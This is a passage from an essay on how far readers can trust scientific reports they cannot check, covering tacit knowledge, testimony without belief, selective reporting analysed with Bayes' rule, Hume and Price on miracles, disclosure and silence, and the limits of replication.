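In other cases, the builders did not know what they were leaving out. The success of one laser depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people then thought unimportant. Collins gives a similar example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A laser's circuit diagram was correct but did not show where the parts were placed, so someone working from it would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from the capacitor to the top electrode would then be too long, and the laser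 would not work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen the capacitor held close to the electrode on a metal frame.

Written information could also mislead by being too exact. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. Another group found this impossibly difficult. A British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

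Collins calls this unwritten part of a skill tacit knowledge. He thought his case was probably unusually suited to illustrating the point, because the field was new and few of the scientists had picked up the necessary skills during their training. He also allowed that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes another case of the problem, a set of Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating piece of sapphire loses. Western scientists first succeeded in repeating them in 1999, about twenty years later, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

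The laser papers failed Gary King's test that a third party should be able to repeat the work without more information from the author. Yet their main claim was true, because the Canadians did have a working laser. A record can therefore justify believing a result without giving enough detail to repeat it. If a chemist follows the crystal report carefully and gets no crystals, the original laboratory may have left out a step it never noticed. A laboratory that made its result up could offer the same explanation, and the text alone may not show which has happened. It is easy to tell whether a laser works, but where success is harder to recognise, scientists can disagree about whether a repeat was competent, a difficulty known as the experimenter's regress.

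### Whether the author has to believe it

Readers usually assume that authors believe what they write. Many philosophers have thought this matters a great deal, because they hold that a speaker can pass on only knowledge he or she already has. Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample is a devout schoolteacher called Stella, who believes in creationism on faith. Stella accepts that the scientific evidence favours evolution and thinks she has a duty to teach what it supports. After consulting reliable books, she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils seem to learn this from her, although she does not believe it and so does not know it.

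Lackey concludes that people learn from a speaker's words, not the speaker's beliefs. *Learning from Words*, in Philosophy Now, calls this the statement view. On this view, Stella's pupils gain knowledge because her statement is reliable, and a sincere but incompetent teacher would be worse for them.

Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, discuss several attempts to save the older view. Paul Faulkner replied that someone further back must still have known the fact, in this case the scientists behind Stella's books. Robert Audi argued, in effect, that if the pupils rely on Stella alone, they do not know, because she would teach whatever the school required. If they also know that the school teaches only truths, then on his argument their knowledge does not come entirely from testimony. Carter and Nickel answer that this second point would rule out almost everything people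 learn in classrooms as knowledge from testimony. Sebastian Kletzl suggested that Stella is really telling the class what the experts say, which she does know. But her pupils take her to be talking about human ancestry, and she does not correct them.

To answer Faulkner, Carter and Nickel imagine a chain in which nobody believes the result. Three capable physicists share a religious doctrine that rules out the existence of a certain particle. One of them observes the particle and submits a paper. The other two referee it, repeat the experiment successfully, and recommend publication. All three keep their faith and still disbelieve in the particle. Stella, who also disbelieves in it, teaches the result to her physics class, and her students seem to come to know that the particle exists. Tyler Burge responds to such cases by saying that the people in the chain have the knowledge collectively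 even if none of them has it individually. Carter and Nickel find this a little dogmatic. They point out that an instrument can display its readings in words and inform its user without knowing anything.

The example is convincing mostly because of the experimental procedure and the two successful repeats. An uncheckable report has no such repeats, so the author's sincerity matters more as evidence. If a reader learns that the technician who signed the crystal report privately doubts that the crystals formed, her doubt is a defeater, at least until the reader finds out the reason for it. The report loses much of its support if she thinks the flask was dirty, but very little if she followed the procedure properly and objects to the result on religious grounds.

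### Conclusions put forward for others to test

In 2021 the philosophers Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright argued that a scientist may properly publish a conclusion that is false, unjustified and not even believed by its author. They also presented this view to general readers in Nautilus' *How to Make Sense of Contradictory Science Papers*. Their example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays consisted of pairs of particles. He was wrong, and he knew of strong evidence against his theory. In a 1910 letter to a colleague, he called it only the best model available and said he did not want to press it too far. Dang and Bright think he behaved well, because his papers provoked other physicists into useful work.

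Their general argument begins with the division of labour. Science benefits when researchers pursue rival approaches, but these lead to incompatible conclusions, so a rule that allowed only true conclusions would forbid papers that science needs. Requiring conclusions to be justified would also exclude too much, they argue, because a researcher's total evidence includes the poor record of new findings on difficult questions, which may outweigh anything that one study can show. Researchers who know about this record may reasonably not believe their own conclusions, so requiring belief would have the odd result of allowing only the ignorant or the arrogant to publish.

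Dang and Bright propose that a paper's conclusion must be one the author would be justified in believing if the only evidence were the author's own properly conducted study and the literature that the field expects people to consult. They limit the argument to papers that scientists write for other specialists. Reports to governments have to meet a higher standard.

Basu, in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, objects to this permissiveness by comparing academics with journalists. Both work towards publication, and the incentives and norms behind fake news are not unique to newspapers. A related problem is that doctors, reporters and investors also read specialist papers, and few of them know that the author may be offering a conclusion only as something worth testing. Authors could avoid the misunderstanding by writing "our data suggest" more often. Dang and Bright agree that this is possible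 but care more about how scientists use a conclusion than about its wording. The wording matters a good deal to readers outside the field, because they can't supply the missing qualification themselves.

The Bragg case also shows less about belief than about truth. Bragg hedged both in print and in private, and someone who calls a theory the best available does not exactly disbelieve it.

Boyle's gap on the page between results and conclusions helps to limit the damage. Dang and Bright defend bold conclusions but set fraud and mistakes aside, so their argument would not have entitled Bragg to misreport his measurements. Nor would it excuse a laboratory for falsely reporting that "the mixture set into crystals by morning". A reader of a specialist paper can still take the authors to be asserting that they did the described work and got the described results. The reader can also usually infer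 that the conclusion is reasonable given those results, but not that the authors would bet on it or that their field accepts it.

### Who vouches for a paper with many authors

The people who signed Hooke's register were meant to have been present for the whole proceeding, whereas each of the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example had seen only part of the work. In 2013 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asked co-authors to have full confidence in the accuracy and integrity of one another's work. This is a much weaker requirement than checking the work, but members of a collaboration as large as Hardwig's may not honestly be able to offer more.

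In *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness* (2016), Torsten Wilholt argues that a group's trustworthiness is not fixed by that of its members, so a paper may be untrustworthy even if each of its authors is trustworthy. Suppose one team passes on every doubtful measurement because it expects a second team to filter them, and the second team assumes that the filtering has already happened. The published figure is then wrong even though everyone is honest and competent. Wilholt also holds that every choice of method trades off the reliability of positive results, the reliability of negative results and the method's power, and that readers must trust the wider research community to have set suitable limits on these trade-offs.

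The institution around a collaboration can introduce errors. Pritchard, in *Pritchard’s reply to commentaries on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’*, mentions that it may give some members more or less credibility than they deserve. A junior analyst may be the only person who has noticed a fault, and the senior author who signs for the whole collaboration may not have listened.

When a paper has 99 signatures, each is usually better read as a partial assurance, covering the work that one person did or supervised, than as a confirmation of the whole result. Someone also has to answer for how the parts fit together. A paper that identifies who was responsible for each part, who compared the parts, and how they did so gives a reader much better grounds for trusting the whole than a bare list of names does. If nobody compared the parts, nobody can vouch for the overall result, even though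 the group may be right.

### Logs and summaries

Suppose a sensor in the crystal laboratory records the temperature every minute, and in the morning the technician writes, "The flask stayed cold overnight." The log is evidence of the sensor's readings and their times, whereas the technician's sentence is evidence of what she thought the readings showed, or perhaps only of what she remembered of them.

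An automatic log reduces a reader's dependence on other people without removing it. Self-interest and boredom don't distort a sensor's readings, but people still decide where to put the sensor, how to calibrate it and which files to keep. Even a perfect record of the temperature near the door is poor evidence about the temperature of a flask elsewhere in the room. A reader who cannot inspect the equipment must rely on testimony that the sensor was in the right place and that nobody edited the file.

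A summary can include facts missing from the log, such as someone opening the refrigerator at midnight. It can also leave out much of what the log records. One of the scientists Collins interviewed said that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five. A complete log of every attempt would show this, but a paper reporting that the laser worked could be true without mentioning it. Boyle's reports of leaks and failures gave readers some of the information such a log would contain, but he chose which failures to include.

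Someone who merely repeats a message falls in between. Carter and Nickel describe a man with laryngitis whose eight-year-old son telephones the internet provider and repeats its instructions aloud. The boy doesn't understand the instructions, but his father uses them to fix the router. The boy is useful because he copies accurately, much as a recording would. If he had tried to explain the instructions in his own words, his father would have had to rely on the boy's understanding as well as his memory.

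It therefore matters whether a document reproduces its logs or only describes them. When a laboratory publishes both the log and the technician's description, a reader can compare them without repeating the experiment. If the log shows that the flask warmed to room temperature for forty minutes, the technician's sentence is wrong, though the crystals may still have formed. If the laboratory publishes only the sentence, the reader will learn of the warming only if the technician noticed it and thought it worth mentioning. System cards, in which AI developers describe a model's training, tests and safeguards at release, consist largely of description.

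## How much an uncheckable report should change a belief

A chemist who reads the crystal report probably had some idea beforehand of how likely the two solutions were to crystallise. The report should make her more confident, by an amount that depends on how easily the laboratory could have published the same sentence if it were false. She could work this amount out by treating degrees of belief as probabilities, which is one of the possible methods. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Hartmann and Sprenger 2010) introduces this approach for philosophers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Owen, Sobel and Alvin Goldman have used it to explain how a hearer can acquire the positive reasons that reductionists require.

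### Bayes' rule and a single report

The main rule takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century clergyman and mathematician. It is simplest to state in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20 percent, for example, means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

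The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the report if the claim is false. The rule follows from two products. The probability that the claim is true and the report appears is the starting probability of the claim times the probability of the report if the claim is true. The probability that the claim is false and the report appears is the starting probability that the claim is false times the probability of the report if the claim is false. Dividing the first product by the second gives the new odds, which equal the starting odds times the likelihood ratio.

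A ratio above 1 supports the claim and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the report should not change the belief, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such evidence neutral.

Let the claim be that the laboratory's recipe works, meaning that the two solutions will normally crystallise if someone mixes them as described. The example needs some assumptions:

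- Before reading the report, the chemist gives the claim a probability of 20 percent.
- If the recipe works, the laboratory will report a success with probability 0.9. It might bungle the run or never write it up.
- If the recipe does not work, the laboratory will still report a success with probability 0.1, because of contamination, a misreading or dishonesty.
- The laboratory makes one attempt, and the chemist is equally likely to come across a report of success whether or not it is true.

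The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. The odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 69 percent. If the laboratory is more careful and would make a false report with probability 0.02, the ratio is 45 and the probability rises to 92 percent.

The chemist gains much less from learning that the laboratory never misses a real success. Changing the 0.9 to 1 while leaving the other figure at 0.1 would raise her confidence only from 69 to 71 percent. She should therefore mostly ask how a laboratory with a useless recipe could have reported a success.

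### Successes chosen from several attempts

Suppose instead that the laboratory tried ten variants of the recipe, differing in details such as stirring speed. It had decided to report any success and leave out the failures. This is selective reporting, which means publishing or omitting results because of how they came out.

This calculation assumes that the variants either all work or all fail, so each has a 90 percent chance of an apparent success if the recipe is good and a 10 percent chance if it is not. It also assumes that, given whether the recipe is good, the outcome of one attempt does not affect the others. With a good recipe, at least one apparent success is almost certain. With a bad one, the chance of no apparent success in ten attempts is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the laboratory still has a 65 percent chance of getting something to report. The likelihood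 ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.65, or about 1.5, and the chemist's confidence that the recipe is good should rise from 20 percent to only about 28 percent.

| Attempts behind the reported success | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 69% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 57% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 38% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 28% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 22% |

The published sentence can be true in every row, and so can a company's report of the best score among several AI models it tested privately. Greater care with each attempt helps but does not remove the problem. If the chance of a false success is 0.02 per attempt, a report of the best of ten attempts brings the chemist's confidence to 58 percent, compared with 92 percent for a report of a single attempt.

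A complete log might reverse her conclusion. On the original figures, each success multiplies the odds by 9 and each failure divides them by 9. If the log showed one success and nine failures, the odds would fall by a factor of about 43 million. The laboratory would then have strong evidence that its recipe was useless, but its readers would know only about the success.

Usually the chemist doesn't know how many attempts the laboratory made. If she thinks beforehand that one attempt and ten attempts are equally likely, the right answer is 39 percent, which is below the midpoint between 69 and 28 percent. Ten attempts are more likely than one to produce a success worth reporting, so the report should raise her probability that the laboratory made ten attempts from 50 to about 73 percent.

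### Hume on miracles and Price on lotteries

Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (1748) contains the best-known argument that some reports are too improbable to believe. *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (Millican, 2025) sets out the argument, which starts from the principle that people should proportion their beliefs to the evidence. Experience shows that witnesses are often but not always right. A miracle, by Hume's definition, violates a law of nature, and people accept a law of nature only because experience has supported it without exception. The evidence against a miracle is therefore as strong as evidence from experience can be. Someone who hears that a dead man has come back to life should ask whether it is less likely that this happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken, and reject the less likely possibility. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood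 "would be more miraculous" than the event.

Hume thought testimony could sometimes support belief in an astonishing event. If writers in every language agreed that the whole earth had been dark for eight days in 1600, and travellers everywhere found the same tradition, he thought philosophers should accept it. But he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had died and returned to the throne a month later, even if her physicians and all of Parliament said so.

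Richard Price, the minister who had Bayes's essay published after Bayes died, replied in his *Four Dissertations* that people constantly believe things that were very unlikely beforehand. He imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine uncommon stories, such as the birth of triplets or a death by lightning. A reader who rejected all nine because each event was rarer than a newspaper error would reject six true stories. Price's stronger example was a lottery, in which any particular result is extremely improbable, yet ordinary testimony convinces people of it. Earman reprints part of the *Four Dissertations* in *Hume's Abject Failure*.

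The likelihood ratio explains why Price was right about the lottery. Suppose there are a million tickets and a newspaper prints the correct winning number 99 percent of the time. When it makes a mistake, it is equally likely to print any of the other 999,999 numbers. If ticket 79 won, the chance that the newspaper prints 79 is 0.99. If another ticket won, the chance is 0.01 divided by 999,999, or about one in a hundred million. The likelihood ratio is about 99 million, which turns odds of a million to one against ticket 79 into odds of 99 to 1 in its favour. The reader should therefore be 99 percent confident that ticket 79 won, which is the same as the newspaper's general reliability. If Hume's maxim applied to ordinary improbable events, the reader would have to reject the report, because a newspaper error is much more common than a win for ticket 79.

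The answer changes if somebody at the newspaper has a reason to name ticket 79. If every error names ticket 79, the chance of a false report that it won is 0.01, the ratio falls to 99, and the probability that it won is about one in ten thousand. A much weaker bias would still matter. If only one error in a thousand named ticket 79, the reader should be about 9 percent confident that it won.

Price imagined a group of people who had bet that a certain number would be drawn first. They would doubt a man who knew about the bet and reported that the number had been drawn, even if he had no money on it, but they would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet. The number was equally improbable in both cases, but the stranger had no reason to name it except that he had heard it drawn.

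Improbability can weaken an honest witness's report, though Price claimed it never does. He considered a heap of 99 white balls and one black ball, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten. He thought the witness's report of a black draw deserved odds of nine to one. But suppose the witness is equally likely to mistake white for black and black for white. In 1,000 draws, the black ball will come up about ten times, and the witness will correctly report it about nine times. The witness will also report black in about 99 of the 990 white draws, so a report of black is true only about one time in twelve. Earman gives the same analysis of an urn with one white ball among a thousand, where such a witness's report of white has only a 1 in 112 probability of being true.

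The cases differ because an honest mistake about the lottery could land on any of 999,999 numbers and rarely lands on 79, whereas every mistake about a white ball in Price's heap produces the same false report of black. Millican argues that Hume overlooked this variety of possible errors. Under Millican's revised maxim, testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that particular event, given that it did not happen, would be less probable than the event itself. This assumes that the event is less probable than a witness's failure to report it if it does happen. A reader therefore needs to know both how improbable the event was beforehand and how often this specific false report would appear.

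A report that crystals formed is more like the report about the ball, since there are only two possible answers. A report that the crystals melted at 143.7 degrees is more like the lottery, because an honest mistake could have produced many other figures. If a theory had predicted 143.7, though, the laboratory is like the man who knew about the bet.

Hume and Price also disagreed about reports of new phenomena. Hume thought an Indian prince reasoned correctly when he refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Price discussed a similar story about a king of Siam and attributed the king's disbelief to ignorance. Experience of water in a hot country is weak evidence of how water behaves in a cold one. Price's point applies well to scientific reports, because a chemist who has never seen anybody combine two solutions shouldn't treat her lack of experience as strong evidence that the mixture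 will not crystallise.

Scholars still disagree about how much this weakens Hume's essay. Earman thought nearly all of it failed. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, called Earman's attack abusive. In his later chapter, he credited Hume with recognizing that base rates matter, though he rejected the maxim as Hume stated it.

### When a second report adds something

Suppose a second laboratory reports that the recipe works. If its report is independent of the first and equally reliable, the chemist multiplies her odds by 9 again, from 2.25 to 20.25, and her probability rises from 69 to 95 percent. If the second laboratory copied the first, its report would have appeared whether or not the recipe works, so the ratio is 1 and her probability stays at 69 percent.

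Two laboratories are independent if, once it is settled whether the recipe works, one laboratory's report makes the other's no more or less likely. Good laboratories can be independent and still tend to agree, because both respond to the facts. According to *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a second witness adds support only if, given the first witness's statement, the second's is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Dependent witnesses can meet this condition to some extent, but a witness who only copies the first cannot.

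Even the possibility of copying makes the second report much weaker evidence. If there is a 50 percent chance that the second laboratory copied the first, and otherwise it worked independently, its report has a probability of 0.95 if the recipe works and 0.55 if it does not. The ratio falls from 9 to about 1.7, and the chemist reaches only 80 percent. Reports can also be dependent without copying. If both laboratories bought their chemicals from the same contaminated batch, they may have made the same mistake.

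Even poor witnesses can be convincing in large numbers if they are truly independent. In 1838 the mathematician Charles Babbage argued against Hume that enough independent witnesses could overcome the improbability of any miracle, provided that each told the truth more often than not. Earman shows that even less reliable witnesses would be enough, as long as each is more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not. Suppose each witness would report a success with probability 0.7 if the recipe works and 0.6 if it does not. Twenty-nine reports of success would raise the chemist's confidence in the recipe from 20 to 95 percent. If the two probabilities were equal, no number of reports would change the chemist's confidence.

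Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, discusses related proofs by Huemer, Olsson, and Bovens and Hartmann that, under certain conditions, agreement among reports cannot make a claim more probable. Other philosophers have used these proofs against coherentism, the view that beliefs can be justified by how well they fit together. For a reader of laboratory reports, the practical question is whether each source has any value as evidence on its own.

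Bovens and Hartmann hold in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* that, other things being equal, a story that fits together well deserves more confidence when its sources are independent and partly reliable. In *Testimony* (2003), they examine how an initially less plausible report from several independent witnesses can deserve more confidence than an initially more plausible one.

Suppose two laboratories each identify the crystals from a list of equally likely compounds. Each laboratory has a 50 percent chance of being completely reliable, and otherwise picks a compound from the list at random. With two compounds on the list, one laboratory's answer has a 75 percent chance of being right, and two matching answers have a 90 percent chance. With a hundred compounds, one answer has only about a 50 percent chance of being right, because each compound was so unlikely to begin with. But two matching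 answers have a 99 percent chance, because two laboratories guessing at random would seldom pick the same compound out of a hundred. As with the lottery, the calculation depends on how errors are distributed. If both laboratories tend to guess the most fashionable compound, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

Many people who say that aliens abducted them draw similar captors and describe similar medical examinations. Earman thinks this similarity would be impressive if the stories were independent, but that it is better evidence of the influence of television and other media. He accepts that investigators could in principle keep witnesses from influencing one another, but they would also have to consider whether human brains tend to produce such experiences.

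Scientists rarely work in isolation. Mayo-Wilson (2014), in *Reliability of testimonial norms in scientific communities*, used a formal model to argue that the reliability of rules for accepting other people's claims depends strongly on who communicates with whom and how often messages go wrong. A reader counting the papers that support a claim should therefore try to find out which ones relied on others.

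### What silence shows

A reader can sometimes learn from what a laboratory did not publish. Economists have studied this with models of a seller who knows more than a buyer. In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. The buyer knows all this and decides how much to buy. Milgrom found that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by acting differently, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, and the salesman discloses everything relevant. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, published as *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

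Suppose the crystal laboratory has measured the purity of its crystals, and every figure from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If readers assumed that an unpublished figure was about 50, the average, any laboratory with a higher figure would do better to publish it. The unpublished figures would then all be below 50, with an average of 25, so laboratories with figures between 25 and 50 would want to publish too. This continues until only a laboratory with the worst possible result has nothing to gain from publishing.

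This result holds only if the laboratory cannot lie about the figure. If readers could not verify the figure, a laboratory with 30 percent purity could claim 95 percent, and so could every other laboratory. Readers would learn nothing from a claim of 95 percent and would have no reason to treat silence as worse, so publishing an uncheckable good result does not start the process.

The reader must also know that the laboratory has a figure. Milgrom acknowledged that his model takes verification to an extreme, since the buyer can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, consider a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces high quality but stays silent about low quality, so the buyer cannot tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test.

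Suppose a reader gives the crystals a 50 percent chance of passing a purity test, and thinks the laboratory would always publish a pass and never a failure. Suppose also that whether the laboratory ran the test is unrelated to the crystals' purity. The likelihood ratio of silence, for the claim that the crystals would pass, is then one minus the probability that the laboratory ran the test. If the reader is 90 percent sure that it did, silence should lower the chance of a pass to 9 percent. If the reader is only 10 percent sure, silence should lower it to 47 percent. Other possible reasons for silence weaken the inference further, such as a negotiation in which disclosing good news would help the other side.

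Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. When a laboratory with many results publishes a short paper, a reader can make much the same assumption about the missing results, as long as the published ones are verifiable. If they are not, even this assumption may be too generous, because some of the published results could be false.

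### The objection that nobody knows these probabilities

Chemists cannot look up the probability that a particular laboratory would make a false report, so the 69 percent in the example is not a measurement. Past frequencies can help, but they depend on which cases a person counts. Earman illustrates the problem with witnesses to miracles. Religious enthusiasts in general may often be deceived, while a group determined to keep false miracles out of its records may rarely be. The crystal laboratory can likewise be counted among all chemistry laboratories, those with good records, or those announcing something surprising.

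Several conclusions hold without exact figures. Unless the chemist is already certain either way, a report supports the claim whenever it is more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. A pure copy of a report adds no support, however strong the original was. Under the assumptions of the ten-variant example, hiding more failed attempts always brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, whatever the two success rates are, provided that a good recipe has the higher one. People who start with different beliefs can also agree about which of two reports is stronger. Milgrom proved that one piece of evidence is more favourable than another for every starting belief exactly when it has the higher likelihood ratio.

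A reader can also try a range of figures and see whether the answer changes. This table uses the ratios from the best-of-ten report, the ordinary single report and the more careful one:

| Belief before the report | Ratio of about 1.5 | Ratio of 9 | Ratio of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 32% | 70% |
| 20% | 28% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 61% | 90% | 98% |

The careful report makes the claim more likely than not from all three starting points. A report does this whenever the starting probability exceeds 1/(1 + ratio). That threshold is about 2 percent for the careful report, 10 percent for the ordinary report, and about 39 percent for the best of ten attempts. After an ordinary report, a chemist who cannot choose between 15 and 30 percent as her starting belief should think the recipe probably works whichever she picks.

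She has a harder problem if she cannot narrow down the chance of a false report. If her starting belief is 20 percent, the report raises it to 92 percent when the probability of a false report is 0.02, but only to 31 percent when it is 0.5. If she knows too little about the laboratory to rule out either figure, the calculation gives her no reason to choose a number in between, and suspending judgement is reasonable. Learning how many attempts the laboratory made, or who else handled the flask, would help her more than refining her starting belief.

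## What repeating a study shows, and what can be known without it

If the chemist had the materials, she could mix the two solutions herself instead of estimating how often the laboratory makes false reports. The meaning of her result would depend on which parts of the original work she copied and which she changed. Schmidt (*Shall We Really Do It Again?*, 2009) found that researchers used "replication" in many senses and had written hardly anything systematic about it. He distinguished five purposes that a rerun can serve.

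### What a rerun can rule out and what it can extend

Three of the purposes concern whether the original result was sound. A rerun can check whether the result was a fluke of one sample, an artefact (the product of a flaw in the set-up, such as a faulty thermometer), or made up. The other two are to check whether the result holds for other groups or materials and whether the hypothesis behind it is right. Schmidt had experiments on people in mind, but his advice about what to change, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies fairly well to chemistry.

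| Purpose | What to change | In the crystal case |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out sampling error | Only the participants or samples | Mix fresh solutions in the same laboratory |
| Rule out an artefact | The setting and the way of measuring | Use other flasks and another test for crystals |
| Rule out fraud | The same things as for an artefact | Have chemists with no tie to the first team do it |
| Extend the result | The kind of participants or samples | Try related compounds |
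| Test the underlying hypothesis | The instructions, setting and measures | Try a new procedure that should also work if the explanation is right |

Repeating the experiment with fresh solutions in the same laboratory would not expose a contaminated flask, because the contamination would probably produce crystals again. If the recipe was invented, an outside team might get no crystals, but that result would not show that anyone had lied. According to the textbook chapter *Replication Studies*, replications can show that a fraudulent claim is wrong, but they cannot identify the fraud.

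Schmidt called a rerun that tests only the underlying hypothesis a conceptual replication, and counted other reruns as kinds of direct replication. Most reruns fall between the two. When a rerun changes more of the original study, a success shows more but a failure is harder to interpret. *Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate* points out that a replication's result may reflect the facts, a weakness in the original design, a different weakness in the rerun, a discrepancy between the two, or a mixture. It argues that most reported experiments are not yet understood well enough to repeat usefully.

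Even an exact replication of a study can give a different result. *Expectations for Replications* describes computer simulations of thousands of ideal replications with the same participants, in which the results differed substantially even though only random measurement error varied. One failed replication is therefore often weak evidence against a report.

### Popper's demand for repeatable effects

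The philosopher Karl Popper thought repetition was essential to science. Leonelli (2018), in *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality*, quotes and rejects his statement that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A scientific claim must be one that anybody could test, at least in principle.
2. Other people can test a claim about an event only if events of that kind recur in some regular way.
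3. If an event happens once and never again, nobody else can distinguish it from a coincidence.
4. So an occurrence that nobody can reproduce has no weight for or against a scientific theory.

Popper was asking how a single event bears on a theory. His argument does not show that the event never happened, or that someone who saw it should doubt it. His second step is the most open to question, because people can also test a claim about a past event by looking for other traces it should have left. Geologists cannot repeat the asteroid impact at the end of the Cretaceous period, but they predicted and found debris from it in rocks around the world.

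The historical evidence for Popper's view is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two cases that the historian Friedrich Steinle compared. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported a material that carried electric current without resistance at 35 degrees above absolute zero. The result contradicted accepted theory, but laboratories around the world reproduced it, and the two men received a Nobel Prize the next year. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke demonstrated his vacuum pump to large audiences. Hardly anyone could have afforded to build another, and his descriptions were probably not good enough to build one from. Still, according to Steinle, nobody doubted his results.

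### Cases in which replication did not decide the matter

In *Replicability of Experiment*, Norton (2015) denies that any general rule of inference connects replication with truth. He accepts that a successful replication usually supports a result and a failed one usually counts against it, but he thinks this depends on the background facts of each case. He describes four cases to show how much it varies.

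The discovery of the bacterium that causes stomach ulcers fits the usual rule that others should repeat a result before it is believed. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren sent a full paper to *The Lancet* in 1984, but the editors could not find reviewers who believed it, since most doctors thought bacteria could not live in stomach acid. Another researcher had the work repeated in his own laboratory, got similar results and told the journal, which then published the paper unaltered.

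The case against cold fusion rested more on physics than on failed replications. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a laboratory bench by passing a current through heavy water with palladium electrodes. Many attempts to repeat this failed. But an advisory panel to the US Department of Energy listed five experiments that had found excess heat and thirteen that had not, and Norton thinks this count alone could not justify dismissing something so valuable. The panel also objected that, according to accepted theory, fusion on that scale should have produced about a billion times more neutrons than the chemists reported, enough to kill everyone in the room. Supporters of cold fusion concluded from much the same evidence that the theory was wrong.

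In Norton's third case, physicists set aside a careful experiment that contradicted an earlier one. The Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 had found no sign of the ether, the medium in which physicists then thought light travelled. Dayton Miller, the president of the American Physical Society, announced in 1925 that he had repeated it on a mountain in California and found an ether wind of about 10 kilometres per second. Einstein privately blamed temperature differences and said he had not taken the result seriously for a minute. Physicists continued to accept relativity, and in 1955 a reanalysis of Miller's data linked his positive readings to temperature variations.

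Norton's last example is prayer for the sick. Randomised trials published in 1988 and 1999 reported that heart patients did better when others prayed for them. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici reported shorter fevers and hospital stays among patients for whom people had prayed years after they left hospital. He later explained that he had written the article as a spoof, to ask whether anyone would believe a well-conducted trial of something entirely outside their picture of the physical world. He thought nobody should run such a trial, because its result could hardly change a probability that was already so low.

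The prayer case is less convincing than the others. Norton himself cites a review of ten trials that found the overall results equivocal, so the prayer trials were not a record of steady success. The Miller and cold fusion cases do show that counting successes and failures cannot settle a question. Repeating a study removes only the errors that vary between runs, so if every laboratory has the same problem with temperature, their agreement proves little.

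*Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction*, a reply to Norton, grants that replication is not a rule of logic but argues that scientists use it to learn which background facts they can rely on. The ulcer case supports this argument. Doctors had treated it as a background fact that the stomach was sterile, and they gave this up because one laboratory after another found the bacterium.

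### Feest and Leonelli on the limits of exact repetition

Feest (2019), in *Why Replication Is Overrated*, objects instead that a repeated effect may not be the effect scientists think it is. In 1993 Frances Rauscher and colleagues reported that people did better on a test of spatial reasoning after listening to a Mozart sonata. Repeating the study exactly might confirm that there was an effect, but it could not show whether the cause was Mozart, the major key or the fast tempo. Feest calls this the problem of conceptual scope. She concludes that direct replication can at most rule out random error, not systematic error.

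Feest thinks conceptual replication does not solve the problem. A researcher who tries a different piece by Mozart has assumed that both pieces affect the listener in the same way, which is the point in question. Psychologists made progress on the Mozart effect by probing such assumptions, which Feest would call exploration rather than replication. Critics who used other tests of spatial ability found no effect, and Rauscher conceded that the effect was confined to the kind of reasoning her own test measured. Others suggested that the music had simply put people in a good mood.

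Her argument is good when the question is what a result means. It does less to show that replication is overrated for finding out whether the reported result occurred at all, which is normally what a reader of an uncheckable report wants to know first. "At most random error" also seems too strong, because a second laboratory with its own equipment can expose a faulty thermometer. In *The value of replications goes beyond replicability*, Feldman lists further uses of replication, including finding mistakes, clarifying theory and improving measurements, some of which are close to what Feest wants from exploration.

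Leonelli argues that the demand for repetition suits some kinds of research much better than others. Software developers can control nearly everything and should get the same output from the same data. Clinical trials come fairly close to this. Researchers who study mice control much less, since food, bedding and light all affect the animals. These researchers may repeat an experiment to find out what makes the results vary.

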